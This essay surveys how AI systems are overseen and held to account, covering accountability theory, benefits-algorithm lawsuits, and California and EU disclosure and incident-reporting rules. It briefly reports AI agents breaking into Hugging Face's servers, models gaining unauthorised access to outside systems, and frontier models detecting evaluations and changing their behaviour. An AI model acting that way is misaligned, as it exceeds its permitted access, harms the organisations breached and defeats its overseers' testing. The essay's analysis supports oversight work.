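# Distributed oversight of AI: who can observe, audit, constrain and stop AI systems, and who answers for harm

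## What oversight consists of and who takes part

Oversight of artificial intelligence means observing, auditing, constraining and stopping AI systems or the organisations behind them. Several groups share the work. Companies monitor and change their own products, outside evaluators test them, legislatures and regulators set limits, courts hear disputes, journalists investigate, and people affected by the systems complain and appeal. Political scientists use the term "polycentric" for arrangements like this, which have several partly independent centres of authority. Much of the vocabulary for describing AI oversight comes from older research on how democracies keep officials in check.

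For example, a public benefits office might wrongly stop a claimant's payments because of a fault in a contractor's software, which may be built on a third company's AI model. Different people are usually responsible for noticing the fault, checking the system before the office uses it, forbidding that use, switching the system off, and correcting the claimant's case.

In March 2019 TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes), introduced a computerised eligibility system called TEDS, which the consulting firm Deloitte built and maintained. Enrollees sued in 2020 and won in August 2024 (Georgetown CCF, *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid*, 2024). *Case Explainer* (Grusin and Edwards, 2024) summarises the court's findings. TennCare knew that TEDS was misjudging eligibility in three disability-related categories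 but kept ending people's coverage for months before it fixed the errors. Its termination notices cited a 95-page collection of rules instead of the rule that applied. It also refused hearings to people who could not show at the outset that they would win. Grusin and Edwards work for an organisation that helped bring the suit, so this is the winning side's account, though they quote the judge at length.

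The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the case describes TEDS as computerised, and this account holds whether or not it counts as AI. Senator Warren's office (2026) notes that US states have begun using AI to help determine eligibility for unemployment benefits, and that the results include wrongful fraud claims.

### Developers and deployers

Deloitte was the developer here, the organisation that builds a system, and TennCare was the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A developer chooses the design and the tests, and can often change the product for many customers at once. A deployer chooses the purpose, decides how much weight its staff give to the output, and holds the records of what happened to people afterwards.

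When two organisations are involved, each can blame the other. Deloitte told KFF Health News that the states own the eligibility systems it supports and that it builds them to the states' specifications. It also said it had found no anomalies causing routine denials to people with disabilities. The Tennessee court did not let the deployer shift responsibility, writing that TennCare "cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers". In Michigan, a judge let claimants sue both state officials and the companies that designed and helped implement MiDAS, a system used by the state's unemployment agency, as the Detroit Free Press reported in *Judge* (2021). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The difficulty of assigning blame among many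 contributors is called the problem of many hands.

Large language models have made the chain longer. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) argue that in 2021 it was reasonable to focus on the team building an application. That team now often builds on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. The model's maker revises it without a published schedule and has only a weak understanding of its new limitations. Percy and d'Avila Garcez want those at each layer to answer for their own contribution, and to pass documentation, test results and contractual guarantees down the chain. A benefits office at the end of the chain would then depend on assurances from companies it has no dealings with.

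### What counts as accountability

Writing about the European Union, Bovens defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, or a single journalist. Many later works have adopted this definition, which is narrower than everyday usage, where "accountability" is often a synonym for openness or good conduct.

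The accountability relationship has three stages: information, debate and judgment. The actor first tells the forum what it did and why. The forum can then challenge the account or the conduct itself. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences ranging from fines and damages to a ruined reputation. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them but requires only that they be possible. For example, a minister who answers to parliament and keeps her job has still given account, because she could have lost it.

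Publishing information covers at most the first stage of accountability. When a company posts a long report about its model, no particular body has a duty to read it, nobody can insist on an answer to a follow-up question, and a poor answer has no consequences for the company unless someone chooses to act on it. Bovens therefore treats transparency as only a prerequisite for accountability. He also distinguishes accountability from consultation, which involves asking people's views before a decision rather than answering to them afterwards.

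A current American dispute has barely reached the first stage. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a six-year trial in six states in which AI algorithms determine whether selected procedures are medically necessary. In June 2026 Democratic lawmakers wrote to the head of the responsible agency asking for data on how well the trial is working, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026). Even if the agency provided all the data, the lawmakers would still need a setting in which it had to answer their questions and a way to act on the answers.

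*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the three stages to assess existing arrangements. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, does poorly. Trade-secret claims block information about its method, and neither the developer nor the jurisdiction has to explain errors in a structured forum, although several jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such tools after criticism. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices as strong. The agency reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of adverse events, and can order label changes or withdraw authorisation. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings, but the comparison is useful because COMPAS is the simpler technology to understand and scores worse because of the institutions around it.

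### Four capacities, and recourse

Accountability describes a relationship. Oversight also needs people who can do particular things, and four capacities cover most of them.

Observing means obtaining information about a system or company, whether the company volunteers it, the law requires its disclosure, or an outsider finds it independently. Auditing means examining a system or organisation against stated claims or standards and judging whether it meets them. The auditor must be someone other than the people who run it. Constraining means setting limits on what anyone may build or use, with penalties for breaking them. Intervening means stopping, suspending, withdrawing or changing a particular system.

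Recourse is the affected person's means of learning about a decision, challenging it and having it corrected. It can fail even where intervention succeeds. Michigan changed MiDAS in 2015 and has since reimbursed people for lost benefits, but some had meanwhile lost homes or gone bankrupt. A court approved a $20 million settlement meant to cover that wider damage, for about 3,000 plaintiffs, only in January 2024. Recourse can also succeed where intervention fails, as when an office reverses one bad decision but leaves the system running for everyone else.

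The powers to observe, audit, constrain and stop AI systems can belong to different parties because access to the inside of an AI company comes mostly from the company itself, while authority to forbid or stop something comes mostly from law. An evaluator working under contract may therefore read test results that no official has seen but have no say over whether the product goes on sale. A regulator with the power to order a withdrawal may first hear of a fault from a newspaper. Ombudsmen have long been in a position similar to the evaluator's. Bovens notes that they can expose mismanagement and recommend a remedy but usually cannot enforce it, so the pressure has to come from parliament.

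COMPAS is an example of the opposite case, in which a body has authority over a system but little ability to inspect it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings about the tool's limitations and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence, but it could not verify the tool's proprietary method.

Some institutions have both binding and advisory powers. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, can bind Meta in individual cases, but its wider recommendations are only advice. A founding member defends the model in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), but concedes that Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board.

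### Who takes part

Developers and deployers are the first overseers because they control the systems day to day. Cloud providers rent out the computing power that many models run on, and can cut off customers who break their terms. Outside evaluators test a company's models or examine its safety claims, usually with its agreement.

Regulators enforce rules within a sector or territory. Legislatures write those rules and question the agencies that apply them. Courts decide whether someone broke the law and can order a remedy, but only once somebody sues or prosecutes. Insurers and investors can attach conditions to their money. Journalists and researchers investigate and publish what they find. KFF Health News, for example, based its reporting on eligibility systems partly on emails obtained through public records requests. Affected people include anyone whose interests a system touches,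 whether or not they use it.

The table shows the basis on which each of these parties usually acts. "Legal power" includes an owner's rights over its own system, "contract" means permission under an agreement, and "influence" means persuasion or publicity. Statutes and contracts vary, so any entry may differ in a particular case.

| Actor | Observe | Audit | Constrain | Intervene | Correct a decision |
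|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Legal power | Contract | Contract | Legal power | Contract |
| Deployers | Legal power | Contract | Contract | Legal power | Legal power |
| Cloud providers | Contract | None | Contract | Contract | None |
| Outside evaluators | Contract | Contract | Influence | Influence | None |
| Regulators | Legal power | Legal power | Legal power | Legal power | Legal power |
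| Legislatures | Legal power | Legal power | Legal power | Influence | Influence |
| Courts | Legal power | Legal power | Legal power | Legal power | Legal power |
| Insurers and investors | Contract | Contract | Contract | Influence | None |
| Journalists and researchers | Influence | Influence | Influence | Influence | Influence |
| Affected people | Legal power | Influence | Influence | Influence | Legal power |

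A row full of legal powers can overstate how much oversight a body provides in practice. Regulators have these powers only within their remit, and they need staff who understand the technology. The Tennessee court had every power in its row, yet it ruled more than five years after TEDS went live. The contract entries are weak for a different reason, since outside evaluators need the consent of the company they examine.

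Legislators can also lack basic facts. In October 2025 US senators wrote to Deloitte and three other contractors that run Medicaid eligibility systems. According to Senator Warren's office (2025), they asked how the states pay the companies, what penalties states may levy for wrongful terminations, and how well the companies can update a system after someone finds an error. A penalty clause is a constraint in the sense above, so by asking about penalties the senators were asking the contractors about the constraints on them.

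An organization that answers to many forums must provide different information to each and meet different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. For example, a benefits agency may satisfy an auditor concerned with overpayments but not a court concerned with fair hearings.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Anyone with the power to oversee must still decide where to look. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) described two ways the US Congress could monitor government agencies, and its terms are still used. "Police patrol" oversight is active and direct. Legislators read documents, commission studies, send people into the field and hold hearings, all of which is costly (Magazinnik, *Class 11*, lecture slides). "Fire alarm" oversight relies on citizens and interest groups to do the monitoring. Congress gives them access to information and standing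 to sue, helps them organise, and responds when they complain.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want re-election will prefer alarms, because complaints direct them to the problems voters care about and other people do most of the work of finding those problems. A legislature that seems to neglect its agencies may therefore be controlling them quite well.

That conclusion depends on the alarm working. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) later reworked the theory, showing that what a legislature learns depends partly on how hard it is to raise the alarm. The agency under scrutiny often influences how hard that is. By screening hearing requests, TennCare in effect limited complaints about itself. Fear can also limit complaints. In *Needed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a speaker on AI and human rights reports meeting people who worry about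 legal action if they protest against a system.

Alarms also miss harm that nobody recognises. Lu (2024), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, argues that harms from algorithms are often small and invisible, which lets them add up while escaping regulators. One of Lu's examples is a risk-prediction algorithm that denied treatment to Black patients in poor health. Each patient sees only her own result, so finding the pattern requires a patrol to compare many patients.

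The Michigan case suggests that a patrol can detect a badly failing system with little effort. Carr puts the MiDAS error rate at 93 percent, so an inspector who pulled ten fraud findings at random would have expected about nine to be wrong. Instead, the fault came out when lawyers for the accused discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations.

Patrols are much worse at catching rare errors. If a system goes wrong once in a thousand cases, an inspector who checks a hundred random files has about a nine in ten chance of finding nothing, whereas a person harmed by a ruinous error has every reason to complain. Inspection before release is also limited because systems that do well in controlled tests can behave unpredictably in use, as Percy and d'Avila Garcez point out. Rost adds that recent frontier models can detect an evaluation and adjust their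 behaviour.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for review. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the department says staff will make all the decisions. Staff may well catch a wrong refusal, and a claimant who gets one can appeal. But a claimant who is selected and then cleared has no refusal to appeal against, even if the review took up her time and worried her. If the model selected some groups unfairly often, few people in those groups could tell, and finding out would take someone with access to all the selections.

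## Why the people affected by AI are owed an account

If a model flags a Universal Credit claimant for review and staff then clear her, she might still think that someone should explain why the model flagged her. Several arguments support her, and they lead to different remedies. Democratic theorists would give her a say in whether the department uses the model at all. Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of domination would give her a way to contest its use. Lawyers ask for a decision with reasons, and economists ask for compensation.

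### A say for everyone a decision affects

Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces the democratic argument to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form, in which everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that a city might then need one electorate for schools and another for zoning, and a friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections.

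Robert Goodin accepted conclusions of that kind in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) and restated his case in *Democratically Binding* (2011). He starts from the premise that people whose choices affect one another should make their laws together. But a government cannot identify the people its policy will affect until it has chosen the policy, and that choice may depend on whom it consults. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect, which in practice gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

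Goodin thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and so won't change the result. That holds only if people vote purely on their interests, and he notes that long-term expatriates may be an exception. He suggests guardians for young children and future generations. He grants that a global electorate may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people's sympathies remain limited.

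A narrower rule would give votes only to people subject to a government's laws, leaving out foreigners harmed by an American company's model. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) finds serious difficulties in even the best version of that rule and suggests treating it as one part of the wider principle.

In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray count not only voting as influence but also speaking at a public hearing, belonging to a union, and laws that make decision-makers review the effects on people's interests. They note that many theorists apply the principle to companies as well as governments. In its most modest use, the principle gives a reason to investigate when a decision damages the important interests of someone who has no influence over it. This version suits AI best because it doesn't require first deciding who in the world should get a vote.

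Saunders objects in *Defining the demos* that the whole approach is misdirected. People are ordinarily not free to injure others, and similar limits could apply to what a democracy may do, whoever votes in it. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would probably gain more from a ban on discrimination than from one vote among millions. But somebody has to write the ban and decide whether employers are obeying it, so who has a say still has to be settled.

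### Power that nobody can contest

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he imagines someone facing a row of open doors, with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. She can walk through whichever she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her. Pettit calls this domination, even if the doorkeeper is kind.

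On the republican view, power is arbitrary when the people under it do not control it, even if it is neither random nor cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives Pettit's example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her the key that evening without dominating her, because she set the terms.

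Some critics reply that non-domination is just security against interference. Pettit answers that a slave with an exceptionally gentle master may be quite secure but still has a master. In an interview with Persuasion, he gave the example of the British Parliament, which repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, in the 1760s but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished.

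Voluntary safety promises by AI companies are open to the same complaint. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. According to Just Security, its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Even if he was right about the competition, the people the promise was meant to protect had no part in the decision to withdraw it.

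Pettit's theory is about control over a person's choices, so it fits some AI cases better than others. A benefits office that can cut off a claimant's income has a good deal of control over how she lives. A developer whose model exposes millions of people to a small risk may be doing something wrong, but it less clearly dominates each of them.

Pettit wants people to be able to find out how their government performs and to challenge it in the courts, the media and the streets, so that the state does not dominate them. Under his "tough-luck test", people who lose from a decision should have grounds to see it as bad luck rather than the work of a will hostile or indifferent to them. Someone who cannot find out which rule a computer applied to her has no such grounds. Rost finds a similar problem with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, because defendants cannot inspect the algorithm or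 contest its inputs, and have only the general right of appeal.

None of this requires a vote on every decision. Pettit would rather have the officials who run elections or compile statistics be appointed than elected, because elected officials would be tempted to please a faction.

### A decision with reasons

The US Constitution bars government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process, and the law treats a statutory benefit such as Medicaid as property. An agency that wants to end the benefit must therefore tell the recipient why and give her a hearing. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that automation was undermining these protections.

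Her main example is Colorado's benefits system, CBMS. Programmers changed more than 900 rules when they turned them into code. The system kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each decision), so staff could not check a case for errors. In 2005 one family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months.

Citron describes a sixty-year-old food stamp recipient who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Federal law counts a person as homeless even while staying temporarily in someone else's home for up to ninety days, and being homeless can mean more food stamps. Colorado's automated benefits system, CBMS, classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, or the code may wrongly exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. CBMS also required caseworkers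 to enter whether she was a "beggar", a question found in neither federal nor state policy, and the answer may have determined the result.

She cannot tell which of these happened, and the difference matters legally. American law gives people hearings about the facts of their own case, but for general rules it lets the public comment before an agency adopts them. The Colorado programmers had in effect written new rules that nobody outside could see or comment on.

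A hearing might not help her either. Citron found that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right. An expert could explain how the system reaches its decisions, but courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost. Working out a system's logic is very expensive for one food stamp case, even though the findings might be used to correct thousands of others.

Of the four arguments, due process is the most precise about what people should get: notice, reasons, a hearing and a record that someone can check. But it applies only when government takes something from a person. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that the same tradition should guide safeguards for automated scoring more generally, with regulators testing the systems and individuals able to challenge adverse decisions. Even with these safeguards, a claimant who wins her hearing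 has no say over whether the agency should use the system.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

When two parties make a deal and a third bears part of the cost, economists call that cost an externality. The two parties don't have to pay it, so they have little reason to reduce it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies this idea to people who bear the costs of AI without sharing in the gains.

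In Ohio, for example, the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A utility has to build for the demand it expects, and if data centres use less than planned, it may be able to recover the cost from other customers if regulators approve. Households can then pay more without using more power. Ohio's utilities commission has responded with a tariff that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

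Not all of the $27 is an externality in the strict sense. Economists usually don't think a price rise caused by new customers needs correcting, since the seller gains what the buyers lose. There is a stronger case for calling the cost of unused capacity an externality, because households pay for somebody else's wrong forecast.

Faivre and Cen's other main example is the writers and artists whose work was used to train AI models without consent or payment. People disagree much more about whether they are owed anything. In a suit by authors against Anthropic, the court held that using the books for training was fair use.

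This argument supports a payment as the remedy. Faivre and Cen think a tax could discourage the harmful activity, compensate the people who bear its costs and fund oversight. But a company that pays a tax on every unit of electricity does not have to explain its conduct to anyone, so compensation can leave people without an account. Prices also work best for things that can be metered. Faivre and Cen accept that privacy loss and discrimination may be poorly suited to taxation, and a tax on discrimination would also let a rich company pay to continue discriminating.

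### Objections

Affected people may be too many and too scattered to hold anyone to account, which is a problem for proposals that depend on voting. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), argues for democratic control of AI but concedes that it is hard to say exactly whom a system affects, and that the answer keeps changing. He therefore proposes bodies for particular sectors. One for the care of older people might include representatives of the residents, the care homes, their staff and carers at home, and groups left out could contest their exclusion. The other remedies depend less on organisation, because one claimant can demand reasons without first finding the others.

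Even a well-organised public will disagree. Claimants may want fewer reviews and taxpayers more, so it is hard to see what answering to "the public interest" would mean. Davidoff (1965), in *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning*, addressed this problem in American cities, where a single agency usually drew up the only plan and residents could only accept or reject it. He saw disagreement as a reason to hear from more people, and wanted each interest group to have its own planner, as people in court have their own lawyers. The planners would put forward rival plans and expose the bias in each other's evidence, and the public agency would still decide. An equivalent for AI would be a claimants' group with the money and data to run its own tests on the department's model.

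Davidoff's scheme depends on professionals, which the political scientist Frances Fox Piven thought was a mistake. According to an editor's note to a reprint of Davidoff's essay, she believed poor people needed power rather than plans, and would get more by bargaining for themselves.

The case for secrecy is harder to answer, because openness sometimes does help the wrong people. A fraudster who knew exactly what the Universal Credit model flags could avoid being flagged. The US government gives a similar reason for refusing to say who is on its terrorist watch list, but this secrecy can harm innocent people. Citron describes an army major whom security staff pulled aside and questioned more than fifteen times, despite his repeated complaints, because he shared a name with a man convicted of a bomb plot.

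Bogiatzis-Gibbons would allow some details to stay secret for a time, but not the existence of a system, because foreign governments are more likely than a country's own citizens to discover it. If the worry is that competitors will learn the details, a court or inspector can often examine the system in confidence. Rost points out that anyone with statistical training could assess COMPAS if given access, but he thinks even full training records would not be enough for models that can tell when someone is testing them.

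Defenders of markets say that customers and investors already discipline companies, and there is a little evidence that investors could. Just Security cites a study by the TechForward Investors initiative of 52 listed US companies, which found that those with formal accountability structures for societal risk had less volatile share prices. But that is a correlation in a small sample, and steadier companies may be more likely to set up such structures. A steady share price also doesn't show that a company harms fewer people.

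The bigger problem is that the people harmed are often not the customers. A benefits office buys the software, and the claimant cannot take her claim to a rival office. An Ohio household may never have bought anything from the companies using the data centre. Competition can even discourage companies from protecting people, as Anthropic's explanation for dropping its commitment suggests.

Finally, experts know far more about AI than the public does, which is a good reason to let them choose test methods and accuracy measures. Bogiatzis-Gibbons agrees, but he wants the public to decide which purposes are acceptable and what values a system should serve, after hearing from experts who disagree with one another. Whether a model wrongly flags disabled claimants is a fact, so Davidoff went too far when he said of city planning that the right course of action is "always a matter of choice, never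 of fact". But someone has to choose how many wrong flags to accept for a given saving in fraud, and in Colorado programmers were making such choices without any authority to do so.

### Who should speak for the public

Most affected people will never take part in overseeing an AI system, and there is disagreement about who should do it for them.

Elected government has the strongest claim to represent everyone equally, and it can compel companies to comply. Pettit adds that elections remind people that officials are their servants. A legislature can also create specialist agencies, so voters do not have to understand the technology. The main weakness is that governments use AI too and have their own interests to protect. TennCare, for example, was a state agency. According to Just Security, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a year when the company was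 resisting the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some commentators saw the label as retaliation.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests separating supervision from the executive. He borrows the idea from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a distinct branch of government to audit and censure officials. Taiwan has adopted a version of it. Such a body could restrict or halt an AI system run by another part of government. Each government use of AI would also need a specific law authorising it and an entry in a public register. Bogiatzis-Gibbons calls this "weak" democratic control, though he doubts that any current system meets the standard.

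In the Just Security essay, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board trusts neither governments nor companies to protect the public. The essay proposes a layer of oversight independent of both, made up of oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils". The boards would make binding decisions and choose their own members from open, worldwide nominations. They would issue guidance before harm occurred and rule on cases afterwards. An industry-wide fund would pay for them, so that none depended on a single company.

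Such bodies are attractive because they can work across borders and do not change hands at elections. Meta's Oversight Board is a working example. It overruled the company's removal of an anti-scam video posted by the Taiwanese authorities, and Meta reversed its decision.

The weakness of these boards is that the public can't choose or remove them. Letting a board pick its own members frees it from the company without making it answer to anyone else, and in Pettit's terms it could become another doorkeeper. Bogiatzis-Gibbons is especially critical of Meta's board, which people have called a "supreme court" despite very little public involvement. He worries that companies will cite such boards as a reason not to have real democratic control. He notes that informal systems of rules have become binding in the past, but mainly in local settings where the participants were roughly equal, had similar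 interests and could watch one another. The AI industry has few of those features.

He himself prefers what he calls "strong" democratic control, which covers private as well as government systems. A national citizens' assembly would decide the purposes for which people may use AI, and a successor assembly would meet regularly to judge whether the technology had changed enough to reopen the question. Assemblies for particular sectors would set more detailed rules, and the decisions would be binding. The proposal's main strength is that it lets the public ask whether a field such as child protection should use AI at all. He argues that existing rules mostly set safeguards without addressing that question.

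It is also the least developed of the three options. Bogiatzis-Gibbons leaves open how the assemblies would choose their members and count their votes. He expects countries to refuse votes to foreigners and thinks international forums would be hard to make binding, so Dahl's friend in Latin America would still have no vote on American AI. The assemblies would also need good information. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the AI systems their city governments use, but when Bogiatzis-Gibbons looked at them, many entries lacked basic figures on accuracy or fairness.

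## How information about AI systems reaches outsiders

Citizens' assemblies and courts can judge an AI system only on the information they have, and most of that information comes from inside the company that built the system. The company may publish it by choice or because a law requires it. Regulators can demand some of it, researchers and journalists can look for it themselves, and occasionally an employee leaks it.

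### What companies choose to publish

Developers of frontier models usually release a system card, also called a model card, with each new model. It describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what risks the testers found. Anyone can read it, but the company chooses the tests, decides which results to include and writes the conclusions. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had made safety publications an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

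Companies sometimes voluntarily disclose their own failures. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revealed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Anthropic then scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues report in *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

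One company's disclosure led a competitor to find problems it had previously missed. But outsiders cannot tell whether other developers ran a similar search, or whether they would have published the results. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to disclose information that is harder to obscure with careful wording. For each important decision, such as releasing a model, a company would record the evidence, any prior objections, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened next. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary naming the person responsible, along with figures such as how many decisions changed after someone objected. The company would also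 have to show that it had used or tested its power to stop a system, or admit that it had not.

A company could start publishing how often it overrides its safety staff without waiting for a law or for its competitors, and without revealing what its models can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a record is of little use if it can't change anything. Publication would also be voluntary, and a company that often overrides its safety staff has the least reason to volunteer.

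### Reports that the law requires

California's SB 53 turned much of this voluntary practice into a legal duty. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors and respond to incidents. They may weaken the framework, but they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

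Every developer the law covers must also publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The basic requirements are light and include the model's intended uses, its supported languages and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. This definition is so narrow that a developer could comply in full without mentioning discrimination or the wrongful loss of benefits that Tennessee's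 Medicaid enrollees suffered.

Even on catastrophic risk, the public gets only partial information. The law requires only summaries, and companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A bigger omission concerns models that a company uses only internally. Developers don't have to publish the report until they make a model available to others, so a model can do a lot of work inside the company before then. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments removed the internal assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

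SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Enforcing this requires someone to discover that a statement is false, but the law does not give the Office of Emergency Services its own power to inspect a company or demand the evidence behind a summary.

European regulators can see more. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also publish a summary of their training content. The Act classes some models, broadly the most capable ones, as having "systemic risk". Developers of these models who sign the EU's code of practice agree to send the AI Office a detailed safety report before putting a model on the market, but they publish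 a summarised version only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. California's regulator gets less detail, but the public there has a firmer right to a summary.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Federal law does not appear to have displaced these state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November 2026) still examined the choices California faced in implementing SB 53. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict.

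### Incident reports

Incident reports are meant to alert the authorities to specific failures soon after they happen. The main American and European rules define "incident" quite differently.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2027 |
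| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident involving a large developer's frontier model | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No general duty |
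| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty |
| EU code of practice, for developers who sign it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty |

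California's threshold is high. Theft or alteration of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The only trigger that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

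*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known incident of 2026, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers the omission a mistake. Under the law's definitions, a break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion meets none of the tests based on harm. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. The EU code could well cover a similar incident, because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in its own right.

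The EU reporting rule for high-risk systems matters most to someone like the benefits claimant in the earlier examples. Software that decides eligibility for public benefits can count as high-risk, and a breach of fundamental-rights law can be a reportable incident even if nobody is physically hurt. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028, so the reporting duty has little practical effect until then. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

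In the United States, older and simpler tools may have no reporting system. Rost finds no systematic way to report or investigate errors in algorithmic sentencing, and no body that monitors the tools across states. A county that discovers a fault has no standard way to warn other counties.

Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. Developers' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but its yearly report may contain only anonymised and combined information. Since only a few companies train models this large, the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep readers from identifying the company involved.

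### When the company is slow to notice

An incident report also depends on the company recognising that something has gone wrong. Drawing on a September 2026 brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

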